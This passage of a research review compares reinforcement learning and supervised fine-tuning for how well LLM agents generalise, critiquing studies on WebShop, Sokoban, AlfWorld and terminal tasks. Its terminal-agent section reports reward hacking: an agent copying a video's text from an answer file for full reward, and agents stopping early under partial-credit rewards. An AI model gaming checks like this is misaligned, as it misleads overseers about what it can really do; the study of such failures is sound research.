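The same analysis also predicts a drawback. As training continued in the researchers' experiments, the RL model settled on one path for each pair of endpoints, and its accuracy on new pairs began to fall. In the theorem by Hou and colleagues, by contrast, RL learns all the valid methods equally. The equivalence with SFT isn't exact for the RL recipe in this report's first section, because that recipe also makes failed attempts less probable.

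Both replies thus attribute the gap to the data rather than the training method. So does *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that read images and tries to close the gap by filtering the SFT examples. But the best SFT data in both replies came largely or entirely from RL-trained models. SFT can pass on what a model learned through RL, but these experiments don't show that a developer could have skipped RL.

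### RL can also make a model narrower

Liu and colleagues found that success in unseen environments fell during RL. They trained Llama-3.1-8B in one environment at a time (WebShop, AlfWorld's household tasks, Sokoban or the simulated laboratory SciWorld), starting from versions with and without an SFT warm-up. Of the 18 held-out scores, 16 ended below the starting model's, and the other two rose by 1.5 points or less.

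For the version with a warm-up, the results were as follows. The last two columns describe the training environment:

| Trained on | Held-in gain | Mean held-out change | Characters per state | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | +20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | +35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | +28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| AlfWorld | +60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

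A state is the text the model reads before each action. The researchers link smaller losses to states rich in information, measured in characters, and to complex planning, measured in steps. Realism did not seem to matter, since the abstract puzzle did less harm than the realistic household.

Four environments are a weak basis for correlations, as the researchers partly acknowledge. A random ordering of the four would match the order of the losses at least as well as state length does 38% of the time. For step count, the figure is 21%. Step count is also a doubtful measure of planning, because a failed attempt counts as the maximum of 50 steps. The four step counts fall in exactly the order in which the starting model's success rates rise, so step count may simply reflect how often the model failed.

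The losses track the held-in gain more closely than they track either property, which suggests that a model loses more in other environments when it learns more in the one it trains on. To test this, the researchers trained longer on Sokoban. The held-in gain reached 68.4 points, more than AlfWorld's, and the mean loss grew to 4.7. That loss is still smaller than AlfWorld's 6.7, so the amount learned isn't the only cause, but Sokoban no longer had an advantage over WebShop.

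### Irrelevant detail, warm-up and explicit reasoning

Liu and colleagues ran a more convincing test by changing one of the two properties directly. In half of the training attempts, they added harmless detail to the state, such as the colour of a wall, and left the task and reward unchanged. Across 15 held-out comparisons, 11 scores rose, 3 fell and 1 stayed the same, for an average increase of 2.8 points. Fourteen of the 15 scores were still below the starting model's, so the extra detail reduced the harm RL did to held-out performance but didn't eliminate it.

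This is good evidence that the text of the states matters, but not that its length does. The added details varied, so the model may have learned to ignore irrelevant details, much as varied move names taught the Sokoban models to read the instructions. The researchers also suggest pasting a random WebShop page into a household scene, but a model trained that way would have seen text from an environment that should be held out.

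The SFT warm-up limited the loss of skill during later RL only in the domain it covered. It included transcripts from AlfWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, but none from Sokoban. After RL on Sokoban, the WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 34.0 with the warm-up and from 34.4 to 15.0 without it. After RL on WebShop, the Sokoban score fell from 14.1 to 9.0 with the warm-up but rose from 12.5 to 12.8 without it. The evidence that the warm-up harms uncovered domains comes only from Sokoban, where scores were low. The evidence that it helps covered domains is stronger, but it doesn't show transfer to an unseen domain, because WebShop was left out of the RL but not the SFT.

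Turning off step-by-step reasoning had the largest effects. A model trained on AlfWorld scored 30.5 on WebShop when it reasoned before acting and 1.0 when it didn't. Reasoning made less difference in AlfWorld itself. When training started without a warm-up, the model that acted directly scored higher there, 77.0 to 73.0, so a developer who looked only at that in-domain score would have dropped the reasoning.

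There were exceptions, such as a shop-trained model whose Sokoban score rose from 9.0 to 12.5 without reasoning. The researchers also turned reasoning off in both training and testing but did not report how the starting model performed without it. Some of the loss may therefore come from being unable to reason during an unfamiliar task, rather than from what the model learned.

### Terminal agents and the variety of earlier training

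In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied models that type commands into a computer's terminal. Before reinforcement learning (RL), they trained Qwen3-8B with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on either a narrow set of about 13,600 transcripts, mainly from two sources, or a diverse set of about 78,000 from many more.

After the narrow SFT, RL raised the training reward and the scores on similar tasks, but scores on four outside benchmarks fell. The same RL raised the outside scores too when it followed the diverse SFT.

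The researchers trace the failure partly to the reward:

*R* = 0.5 × (share of checks passed) + 0.5 × (1 if all checks pass, otherwise 0).

An attempt that passes six of ten checks and then stops earns 0.3. If the other attempts in its group pass fewer checks, training makes this one more likely. With an all-or-nothing reward, every attempt in that group would earn 0, so the model would learn nothing from it. The agents' outputs got shorter during training, which is consistent with stopping early. With the diverse SFT, however, outside scores improved under both rewards. The researchers suggest that a model able to finish the tasks is less likely to take shortcuts.

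This experiment changes the amount of SFT data as well as its variety. In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues drew a random subset of the diverse data, the same size as the narrow set. The two sets gave similar scores after SFT, but the diverse subset gave clearly higher scores after RL. Variety therefore mattered at equal size, though this second experiment used cleaner RL tasks and did not reproduce the reversal. The diverse data may also have helped because it was more relevant. The narrow data contained almost no examples of running Python or installing software, which are common in terminal work.

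The cleaner tasks were necessary because automatic checks are often faulty. Another model audited a public collection of terminal tasks and found defects in more than 60% of them. In one case, an agent had to recover a news ticker from a video. Its own reconstruction was poor, so it copied the text from an answer file it could open. It received the full reward for this habit, which is useless on tasks without such a file.

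Directly rewarding good habits gave mixed results. Agents that checked their work before finishing had succeeded more often, but when the researchers rewarded checking, the agents checked more and did no better overall. A penalty for repeating commands improved scores.

RL on a few kinds of terminal task carried over well. The researchers sorted their tasks into eight domains and trained on only two, debugging and system administration. Success on new tasks rose by an average of 14 points in those two domains and 17 points in the other six. Liu and colleagues also used RL but mostly saw performance fall. The results may differ because the new terminal tasks were closer to what the model had been trained on. All eight terminal domains share a tool, a task generator and a style of checking, and the SFT had already covered many of the commands, whereas a shop and a box puzzle have almost nothing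 in common.

### Which comparisons change only one thing

| Comparison | Intended difference | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues: more SFT or RL | Training method | Fixed answers or the model's own attempts; feedback |
| Lin and colleagues: fixed or varied move names in Sokoban | Prompt variety | Nothing important |
| Lin and colleagues: bare answers or reasoning | Explicit reasoning | The reasoning comes from an RL-trained model |
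| Hou and colleagues: few or many solutions from one source | Amount of data | Coverage of rare methods |
| Liu and colleagues: plain or padded states | State detail | Length and variety change together |
| Yao and colleagues: two SFT sets of equal size | Data variety | Relevance to the tests |
| Yao and colleagues: partial or all-or-nothing reward | Reward design | Nothing important, but on faulty tasks |

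Prompt variety has the cleanest evidence and the largest effect, raising the share of puzzles solved under new names from 0% to 88%, but it fixes only one kind of failure. The evidence for data variety is good, although no study separates variety from relevance. Reward design can clearly teach bad habits, and how much harm it does seems to depend on what the model could do beforehand.

Of the four factors, the training method has been isolated least. Switching from SFT to RL nearly always changes the training data too, because the model starts to learn from its own attempts. In the simple case that Wang and colleagues analysed, the data is the only difference between the two methods. The claim that RL tends to produce better training data is therefore safer than the claim that SFT can only memorise.

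None of these studies trains models with RL and SFT on the same varied prompts and then tests both on a tool in a new domain. For the film-trained model, this comparison would take four training runs: SFT and RL, each with fixed command names and with names that change from question to question. Each SFT run should use correct transcripts produced by the matching RL run, so that both methods train on the same solutions. If SFT with varied names did as well on the medical graph as RL with varied names, RL's advantage would come from finding good transcripts. If RL stayed ahead, something else in the method would matter, such as learning from failed attempts.
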